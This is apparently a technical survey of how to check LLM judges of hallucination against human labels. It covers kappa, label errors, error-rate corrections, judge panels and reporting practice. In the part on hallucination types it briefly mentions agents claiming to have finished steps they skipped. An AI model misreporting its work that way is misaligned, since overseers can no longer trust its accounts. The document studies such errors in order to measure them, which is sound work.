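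Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, found better agreement on single claims. Models received a brief of computed facts about a neighbourhood in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi, such as the number of residents and shops, and answered questions about it. A person and a judge, Claude Fable 5.1, each labelled 2,203 claims from the answers as a correct reading of the brief, a misreading of it, acceptable outside knowledge, or a hallucination.

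The person and the judge chose the same label for 85.0% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.685. Merging the labels into "acceptable" and "wrong" raised agreement to 91.6% and kappa to 0.74, so about 145 of the 330 disagreements were over where a claim came from or what kind of error it was, not whether it was acceptable.

Agreement was lower (a kappa of 0.62) when the user's question contained a false premise, such as praising the easy walk to supermarkets in an area where the brief listed none. Paris, whose brief described many more shops and services, also had a lower kappa than the other two cities. Even so, the error rates that the person and the judge found for each model correlated at 0.96. Their disagreements over particular claims mostly averaged out, although the judge was usually stricter.

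### When an answer adds a little too much

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, shows how one change in the grading rules can expose disagreement. Two models answered three-part questions on subjects such as visas and university admissions, using supplied material that often covered only some of the parts. A judge gave a verdict on each part. In three rounds, Mohammadi labelled 30 parts without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compared the labels with the verdicts.

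| Round | Rules | Parts on which both agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No verdict for a correct answer with an added claim | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| 2 | New verdict for added claims | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Clearer rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |
| 3 | Clearer rules, Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 22 of 30 | 0.61 |

In the first round, the judge mainly had to decide whether a part had been answered and whether the material covered it. Both disagreements were about correct answers that contained something extra, and the rules had no verdict for these. Agreement fell sharply after Mohammadi added one. Each round used a different small set of responses, so the exact sizes of the changes aren't reliable, but most disagreements in the last round were again about added claims.

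The two judges in the last round also differed from each other mainly on additions. In Haiku's answers, Haiku found an added claim in 25% of the parts that the material covered, while Sonnet found one in 56%. For Llama 3.1's answers, the figures were 26% and 41%. These answers came from models that had not been told to stay within the material. The judges were closer on whether the models made claims about parts the material didn't cover. The rates were 71% and 85% for Haiku's answers, and 90% and 93% for Llama's.

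Changing the judge also removed the difference between the two models. The share of parts Haiku handled correctly was 10 percentage points higher than Llama's when Haiku was the judge, but 2 points lower when Sonnet was, a difference too small to separate from chance. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, but Mohammadi points out that the two models also write differently, and the study can't separate these explanations.

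### Why 91% agreement can be poor

Raw agreement is especially misleading when one verdict is rare. Badave and colleagues sorted hallucinations into five types, including one they call referential, which is a mention of something that never appeared earlier in the record, such as a result that no tool returned. All 225 records had labels for this type.

| | Judge: referential hallucination | Judge: none |
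|---|---|---|
| **Person: referential hallucination** | 3 | 14 |
| **Person: none** | 7 | 201 |

The person and the judge agreed on 3 + 201 = 204 of the 225 records, or 90.7%, which sounds excellent. But the person found this type in only 17 records (7.6%) and the judge in 10 (4.4%). By chance, both would report it in 0.076 × 0.044 = 0.003 of the records, and neither would report it in 0.924 × 0.956 = 0.883. Expected agreement is therefore about 0.887, and

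κ = (0.907 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.18

The judge found only 3 of the person's 17 cases of this type, and 7 of its 10 reports were wrong by the person's labels. Almost all the agreement came from records in which neither found a case. A judge that never reported this type would have agreed with the person more often, on 208 records (92.4%), but its kappa would be 0.

For procedural hallucinations, such as claiming to have finished a step that the agent skipped, raw agreement was lower, at 80.9%, but kappa was 0.61. The person found this type in 95 records and the judge in 104, and both found it in 78. The judge was much worse at detecting referential hallucinations, even though raw agreement on them was higher, so comparing only the raw percentages would be misleading.

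Kappa corrects for this, but it also changes with the share of hallucinated answers, even if the judge's skill stays the same. Suppose a judge always catches 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones.

| Share of answers that are hallucinated | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 0.75 |
| 5% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 0.55 |
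| 1% | 94.9% | 93.4% | 0.22 |

As hallucinations get rarer, raw agreement rises and kappa falls, although the judge hasn't changed and is just as able to recognize a hallucination. At a hallucination rate of 1%, its false alarms outnumber the real hallucinations it catches by about six to one. The low kappa reflects the fact that most of its flags would be wrong.

Comparing kappas across studies is risky because kappa can be low when one verdict is rare. The person in the industrial study judged 68% of the records to be hallucinated, and the checkers in Chaganti rejected about half of the claims, so their kappas of 0.46 and 0.50 reflect real disagreement, not just the rarity of one verdict. A kappa of 0.5 on answers with almost no hallucinations could come from a considerably better judge.

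### Why some studies report much higher agreement

Some of the highest agreement figures in this field are for judging correctness. When Ye and colleagues' judge accepted a short answer, people agreed 97.6% of the time, and Chandak and colleagues' judges did similarly well at matching mathematics answers to references. Neither result measures how well a judge can find an unsupported detail.

In Valjakka and colleagues' study, even the best judges disagreed with the annotator roughly four times as often on long answers as on short ones. Long answers contain more claims, and if one unsupported claim makes the whole answer hallucinated, two raters who disagree about a single claim can reach opposite verdicts.

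How the prompt defines hallucination matters at least as much. In the same study, most of GPT-5.4's disagreement with the annotator disappeared when true additions no longer counted as hallucinations.

Judges can still agree closely with people on real hallucination verdicts. GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on MMHal-Bench, and GPT-5.2 agreed with them 95% of the time on the remote-sensing images. The early models' errors on MMHal-Bench may have been easy to spot, since Amirloo and colleagues disagreed with the same judge much more often on newer models. In the remote-sensing study, GPT-5.2 could see the image, but so could the two judges that agreed with people less often, so good evidence doesn't guarantee high agreement.

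MISHAP-Bench had a kappa of 0.797 and used a separate rubric for every question, which settled many borderline cases in advance. The studies with lower agreement left more borderline cases to the raters or deliberately included such cases. Because the studies differ in several ways, we can't say how much each difference contributes to the gap in agreement, except where researchers changed the criterion and kept the answers the same.

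### Where the disagreements come from

The disagreements have five main causes, which the photograph of the woman slicing bread while a cat watches can illustrate.

| Cause | Claim in an answer | Why two raters might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | "The knife is serrated." | One flags every unsupported claim, the other only contradicted ones |
| Evidence | "The cat is grey." | One reads the caption, the other sees the photograph |
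| Inference | "She is holding a knife." | One thinks this follows from slicing, the other doesn't |
| Strengthened wording | "She is slicing the whole loaf." | One treats it as a paraphrase, the other as an added claim |
| Plain error | "A dog is watching." | One overlooks the contradiction |

Raters who seem to use the same categories can apply different criteria. In the industrial study, the definition of a referential hallucination covers anything absent from the earlier steps of the record, while the judge's prompt describes it as a reference to something that doesn't exist. If an agent cites a reading from a real sensor but never retrieved it, the definition covers the mistake, but the prompt's wording might not. This difference could help explain why the judge missed so many of the reviewers' cases. It can't fully explain the disagreement, because the prompt and the definitions also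 differ on hallucinations of scope, where kappa was 0.66, the highest of the five types.

Mohammadi found a simpler difference in criteria when testing Ragas's faithfulness metric on 20 responses. The metric treats anything the material doesn't state as unsupported, including advice and the sentence "I don't have that information". It found fault with all 20 responses, while Mohammadi considered five of them clean. Raw agreement was 75%, but kappa would be 0 because the metric gave every response the same verdict. The metric worked as designed, but it was unsuitable for a test in which a model should sometimes admit that it can't answer.

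Many of the disagreements in Sousa and colleagues' study probably arose because the judge and the people used different evidence. In 56 cases, the judge rated the reasoning low for faithfulness and the people rated it high. This reasoning was about as long as the reasoning the judge rated high, but it mentioned fewer spatial relations (7.7 on average, compared with 10.4). The researchers think the judge marked it down for not referring to the relations in the scene graph, while people who looked at the picture found it reasonable.

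The criterion may also have contributed here, because reasoning can mention few relations without saying anything false. In one case, a model was asked whether a teddy bear was to the right of some bears hanging from the ceiling, and it restated the question as a fact. The answer was correct, but the judge gave it 0.5 for faithfulness and people gave it 0.3 on average. A grader that checked each claim against the picture would have found nothing unsupported. The raters marked the answer down for a lack of reasoning, which is closer to incompleteness than to hallucination.

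The largest group of disagreements in Perez's study, 88 cases, came from inference. The person thought a general remark (for example, that convenience stores offer little fresh produce) followed from the brief, while the judge considered it outside knowledge. Another 51 disagreements were about conclusions drawn from a false claim. The person marked the conclusion wrong because it rested on an error, but the judge assessed it separately and found it acceptable. A grader faces the same problem if a model invents a dog in the bread photograph and adds that the woman has an animal for company. The remark is true because of the cat, but the model based it on the invented dog.

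Answers that overstate the evidence are harder to notice because they otherwise stay close to it. In one of Mohammadi's examples, the material gives 6.5 as the English test score required by most programmes, and the model's answer gives it as the required score without the word "most". In another, the material lists consent as one possible legal basis for handling someone's data, and the answer makes explicit consent a requirement. Most of the important words in these answers have counterparts in the material, so a judge that looks for matching words will probably pass them. But the first answer could seriously mislead a student whose programme requires a higher score.

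Some disagreements come from mistakes, by human labelers as well as by judges. Mohammadi reviewed the 22 disagreements from the second round and from the third round with Haiku as judge. The human label was wrong in ten cases, the judge's verdict was wrong in six, and the other six were borderline. Mohammadi had written the rules and assigned the original labels, so the review wasn't independent. But if it is roughly right, treating every disagreement as the judge's error would have wrongly counted at least ten against the judge.

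## Checking the grader against people and reporting both scores

People make mistakes too, so anyone who measures a judge against human labels needs to know how good those labels are.

### One label for a whole text

Most faithfulness benchmarks store a single human label for each text and define a text as unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether annotators apply that rule. They had five open-weight models judge every sentence in four collections, mostly of summaries, then took the minimum and the mean of the verdicts for each text. The minimum is 1 only if every sentence passes, and the mean is the share of sentences that pass. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. If annotators follow the strict rule, their labels should correlate more closely with the minimum than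 with the mean.

The labels correlated more closely with the mean for all five judges on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two. The table gives the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge, along with a check on individual texts.

| Collection | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Texts people passed but all five judges faulted | Flagged sentences that an annotator confirmed as unfaithful |
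|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

Careless judges could produce the same pattern, because wrongly flagging one sentence lowers the minimum to 0 but barely changes the mean. Zhang and colleagues measured the judges' error rates on 100 texts and calculated that they were too low to explain the result. But the calculation assumes that a judge errs equally often on sound and unsound sentences, which isn't true of many judges.

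The last column is more direct evidence. One annotator agreed with the judges on 61 of the 78 sentences that all five had flagged in texts people had passed. The annotator was one of the authors and labeled only flagged sentences, so they knew the judges' verdict. Even so, many of the original passing labels were probably wrong by the benchmarks' own rule.

The problem remains when people label single sentences. In two other collections, people labelled sentences of about five claims each, and their labels again followed the mean of each judge's claim scores more closely than the minimum. All five judges rejected at least one claim in 13.9% of the sentences people had passed in one collection and 9.8% in the other. The annotator confirmed the rejection in nine of the 20 cases reviewed, so the judges were wrong there about as often as the people.

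Some of a judge's false positives may be annotator mistakes. Suppose an annotator reads a long, mostly accurate description of the bread photograph and passes it despite its false claim about a dog. A judge that correctly flags the claim is then scored as having made a false positive. It is safer to have people label each claim and let a program apply the rule for combining the labels.

### Reconsidering a label after seeing a model's reasons

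In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues looked for wrong labels in two collections of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each summary with its article, explained their verdicts, and quoted a hallucinated passage if they found one. At least one model disagreed with the stored label on 41 of the 235 QAGS-C summaries and 242 of the 1,600 in SummEval. Two of the authors then reviewed all 41 cases from QAGS-C and 100 from SummEval and decided each label again. They could see the old label and both models' explanations and quoted passages.

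They changed 22 of the 41 labels and 78 of the 100. The published percentages show that how often they changed a label depended heavily on which way the models disagreed.

| Old label | Verdict of the disagreeing model or models | Cases | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Hallucinated | 78 | 72 (92%) |
| Hallucinated | Sound | 63 | 28 (44%) |

When a model pointed to a hallucination, people nearly always agreed, perhaps because a quoted passage is easy to check and the models were usually right. SummEval counts a summary as sound only if three experts all gave it full marks for consistency, yet 56 of the 72 changes in the first row changed a label from sound to unsound. Experts who judge a whole summary at once could well have missed that many small errors.

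The models' reasons may also have swayed the two people. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons can influence decisions. The study had no control group that reconsidered the same cases without seeing the reasons, so the two explanations can't be separated. The two people also used their own definitions of hallucination, which may have been stricter than the experts'. If they still disagreed after discussing a case, the models' verdicts counted as two of the five votes that settled it.

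Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% with the new labels. The new figure probably overstates the model's accuracy, because nobody rechecked the cases where both models had agreed with the old label, so any mistakes they shared with the original annotators remain in the labels.

Seeing a model's output may influence human annotators. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a language model's suggestions affected crowd workers' labels on a deliberately ambiguous task. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes the simple safeguard of revealing the model's output only after annotators have recorded their own judgment.

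### Finding claims and checking them

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, compared a judge with people on checking whether cited works exist as cited and whether they support the claims. In the benchmark, models answer questions on law, research, medicine and coding over several turns, and have to cite sources for their factual claims. Outside the coding questions, the judge lists the claims in a reply and looks up the cited works to make both checks. Two postgraduate students did the same by hand for ten replies about research, which took around ten hours.

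The judge listed 128 claims, and 120 of them were on both students' lists. The researchers examined the other eight and decided that three were valid claims both students had missed, four were valid claims one student had missed, and one should have been left out. The judge missed none of the students' claims.

The students did better at checking whether a source supported a claim.

| | Work exists as cited | Work supports the claim |
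|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two students | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Agreement between the judge and the students' consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |

The gap in the last column is five or six claims out of about 120, all from ten replies in one field. This sample is too small to estimate the judge's accuracy precisely.

The reasons for the disagreements are more useful. The students disagreed mostly because one wanted the claim's own terms to appear in the source, while the other accepted the same idea in different words. The judge was sometimes too strict about wording and sometimes too lenient. It also rejected a citation because the article ended on page 645 instead of 644. A written rule about paraphrases and small citation errors could have prevented much of the disagreement.

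A judge's list of claims can help human annotators, who may overlook some claims. The list doesn't include the judge's verdicts, so it is less likely to sway annotators than a reason or a marked passage would be.

### A procedure for validating a judge

These findings suggest the following procedure:

1. Write down the criterion, the evidence set, and the rules for refusals, guesses and paraphrases.
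2. Draw a random sample of answers from the model being tested.
3. Have two people label every claim independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
4. Calculate kappa between the two people, then have them settle their conflicts and record the reason for each decision.
5. Compare the judge with the settled labels, and report kappa along with the numbers of false positives and false negatives.
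6. If the comparison leads to changes in the prompt, test the new prompt on answers that played no part in the changes.
7. Repeat the check for each new judge, prompt or answering model.

Labelling a random sample can waste effort on easy cases. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, used a second judge to find the hard ones. DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One author labelled all 252, plus 252 sampled from the cases where the judges agreed, without seeing either judge's verdicts.

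The labelled set contained far too many hard cases, so the researchers weighted the two groups by how common they were among the 3,000 responses. With weighting, DeepSeek agreed with the author on 91.4% of verdicts (a kappa of 0.83), compared with roughly 77% without it. DeepSeek tended to be stricter than the author, and Claude more lenient. The labelled set includes cases where the judges agreed, so it can also reveal mistakes they share.

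The check is worth repeating for every answering model, even when the judge and prompt stay the same, though this is a lot of work. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that each new release of a system changes the outputs the judge has to assess, so the judge's error rate can change too. In Valjakka and colleagues' data, GPT-5-mini with the strict faithfulness prompt passed 63% of the sound answers from Gemma, 58% of those from Llama, and only 20% of those from Mistral.

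### Correcting a measured rate for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra can correct the hallucination rate it reports. Sensitivity is the share of truly hallucinated answers that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. The judge's flags are a mixture of real hallucinations and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

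Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula.

The counts for GPT-5-mini on Llama's 300 answers make a good example.

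| | Judge: hallucinated | Judge: sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: hallucinated** | 131 | 3 |
| **Person: sound** | 70 | 96 |

The judge flagged 201 of the 300 answers, or 67%, although the person found hallucinations in only 134. Sensitivity is 131/134 = 0.9776 and specificity is 96/166 = 0.5783, so

true rate = (0.6700 + 0.5783 − 1) / (0.9776 + 0.5783 − 1) = 0.2483 / 0.5559 ≈ 44.7%

That is exactly 134 out of 300, but it doesn't prove that the correction works. The error rates came from the same 300 answers, so the formula only undoes the arithmetic that produced the 201 flags.

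In real use, the error rates come from a labelled sample and the flagged rate from other answers that nobody has labelled. Both are uncertain. Suppose the judge also flags 67% of 300 new answers from the same model. Write f for the flagged rate, t for the corrected rate, and n for the number of new answers. The labelled sample contains m₁ hallucinated and m₀ sound answers. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, which in this notation is

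[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

With the counts above, the 95% interval for the true rate is 44.7% plus or minus about 12 points, or 32% to 57%. The main problem is that the denominator shrinks as the judge gets closer to guessing, which magnifies every other uncertainty. If the judge were guessing, its sensitivity and specificity would add up to 1 and the denominator would be 0.

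Judging more answers helps only up to a point. The table gives the interval width for the same judge with the strict prompt and with the factual-correctness prompt. The factual-correctness prompt produced 15 false positives and 21 false negatives on the same answers.

| Estimate based on 300 human labels | Strict prompt | Factual-correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected rate, 300 new judged answers | ±12.3 points | ±8.9 points |
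| Corrected rate, unlimited judged answers | ±7.7 points | ±4.9 points |
| Human labels alone | ±5.6 points | ±5.6 points |

With the strict prompt, the developer would do better to ignore the judge and report the rate from the 300 human labels. With the other prompt, the judge helps a little, but only after thousands of answers. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of answer has to be right at least 85% of the time to beat human labels alone, even with unlimited answers and a true rate of 50%. At a true rate of 10%, it has to be right about 93% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses, was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

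A newer method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of a weak judge. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains, it combines a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. A tuned version called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adjusts it:

estimated rate = human rate + λ × (flagged rate on new answers − flagged rate on labelled answers)

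The weight λ shrinks towards 0 when the judge's verdicts correlate weakly with the human labels, so a useless judge does almost no harm. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* cites a proof that a judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. In the example, ρ is 0.59 with the strict prompt, so the 300 labels are worth at most about 460. With the factual-correctness prompt, ρ is 0.76 and they are worth up to about 700, so choosing the right criterion was worth more than 200 extra human labels.

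*The RAT* (2026) found a similar limit in practice. Its judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked too many failures as passes, and even large numbers of its verdicts couldn't replace a modest number of human labels.

### Borrowed error rates can make a comparison worse

Since labels are expensive, a developer may want to measure the judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for other models. The table shows the results of doing this with the judge's error rates on Llama's answers, using the strict prompt.

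| Model | Flagged by the judge | Corrected with Llama's error rates | Rate found by the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.3% | 27.3% | 38.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 89.3% | 84.8% | 51.0% |

The correction brings each rate somewhat closer to the annotator's, but it makes the difference between the two models much less accurate. The annotator found that Mistral's hallucination rate was 13 points higher than Gemma's. The raw flags give a difference of 32 points, and the "corrected" rates give 58.

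Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two models' scores with shared judge error rates can also favor the less accurate model. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model put the two almost level, but the interval was more than 100 points wide, too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

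Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) for each model. In the biology example, it was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, so the judge was almost guessing about Gemma and did better on Qwen. When a judge is that weak, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking whichever correction gives the best result.

PPI++ also generally needs separate labels for each model. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula stays unbiased when the labelled sample and the new answers have different hallucination rates, as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. The basic form of prediction-powered inference does not stay unbiased under those conditions.

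No correction can fix errors in the human labels. If annotators passed texts with small errors, the judge's specificity will look lower than it is, and the formula will lower the hallucination rate to the annotators' mistaken figure.

### A panel of judges or a single one

Developers often try to reduce a judge's errors by taking a majority vote among several judges. In theory, this works well. If three judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 98% of the time.

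Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested almost exactly this case. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses and were right 92% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right only 93.3% of the time, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The average pairwise correlation between their errors was 0.56.

This formula estimates how many independent judges a panel of n is worth, where r is the average correlation between errors:

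effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The three frontier judges were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues' main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each. The correlation between their errors was only 0.21, but the panel was still equivalent to just 3.5 independent judges. A mixed panel of 11 frontier and small judges was equivalent to 3.8 but was less accurate (91.5%) than the three frontier judges, so being equivalent to more independent judges doesn't guarantee better verdicts.

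In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) studied a task closer to caption checking. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. On a collection that uses Bowman and colleagues' sentences about photographs, the panel of nine was right 77.7% of the time and the best single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 84.2% of the time. On a second collection, the panel scored 72.0% and the best single judge 71.8%.

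In that second collection, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. About half of these wrong labels were "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of all pairs. The judges apparently applied that label more broadly than the human annotators did. If every judge on a panel labels an unmentioned serrated knife a contradiction of the caption, a vote can't correct the error.

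Using judges from different model families doesn't reliably make their errors independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that it didn't when the judges shared a prompt. Asking the same model several times helps even less. Repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one test.

Panels still have some uses, even though they lose to the best single judge. Kohli notes that earlier research found them better than the average single judge. Without human labels, nobody knows which judge is best, and a panel protects against picking a bad one. Voting also removes occasional slips, such as overlooking the dog. For each of eight factuality datasets, Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples to choose a voting method, and their procedure selected a plain majority over more elaborate methods every time.

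Once a developer has human labels, the best single judge is usually cheaper than a panel and about as good. A second judge can help find cases for people to check. If a developer uses a panel, each answer should count as one observation in any statistical test, however many judges voted on it. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference between two systems looked significant in a test that counted every vote separately but not in one that counted each item once.

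### Reporting correctness and faithfulness

A single average of correctness and faithfulness can give the same score to models with opposite problems. Here are two invented models that each answered 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and faithful | 45 | 45 |
| Correct but unfaithful | 45 | 5 |
| Incorrect but faithful | 5 | 45 |
| Incorrect and unfaithful | 5 | 5 |
| **Correctness** | 90% | 50% |
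| **Faithfulness** | 50% | 90% |
| **Average of the two** | 70% | 70% |
| **Refusals** | 2% | 40% |

Model A usually gets the answer right but invents something in half of its replies. Model B rarely invents anything but declines to answer 40% of the questions. Both models have the same average score and the same share of answers that pass both tests. Model A is the better choice for counting boxes in a warehouse, and model B may be better for describing photographs to a blind person.

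Real models can have similar averages even when they differ on coverage and no-contradiction. In Cheng and colleagues' results, the two scores average 63.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.3% for GPT-5, but Gemini scores almost eight points higher on coverage and GPT-5 about six points higher on no-contradiction.

A report should therefore give all four cells and list refusals separately, instead of mixing them with irrelevant remarks in the cell for incorrect but faithful answers. Questions that the source can't answer need their own table, because a refusal may be the correct answer.

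Readers also need to know how the grader produced the numbers, so the next table shows what to state. The entries are invented, except for the judge's errors and the rates, which come from GPT-5-mini grading Llama's answers with the factual-correctness prompt.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Criterion | An answer is hallucinated if any claim conflicts with the evidence or is a false specific detail |
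| Evidence set | Human-written caption, reference answer and image |
| Judge | Exact model version, settings and full prompt, with a separate call for each score |
| Human labels | 300 answers from the tested model, two annotators who didn't see the judge's verdicts, kappa of 0.81 |
| Judge's errors | 15 of 166 sound answers flagged, 21 of 134 hallucinated answers passed |
| Hallucination rate | 42.7% flagged, 44.7% after correction, 95% interval from 36% to 54% |
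| Unsettled claims | 6% of all claims, counted as sound |

The interval assumes 300 new answers. Fiedler recommends stating which sources of uncertainty an interval covers, because an interval based only on the number of test questions leaves out the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. When two models answer the same questions, the interval for the difference between them should be based on a question-by-question comparison of their answers.

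Correcting the four cells is harder than correcting the two totals, because the correctness judge also makes errors and both judges may be wrong about the same answers. Lee and colleagues extend their correction to more than two categories, so a developer could treat the cells as four possible verdicts. But this requires enough human labels in each cell, and 300 answers from model A would include only about 15 that are incorrect but faithful. With so few, it is better to publish the raw cells, labeled as uncorrected, and give corrected figures only for the totals.
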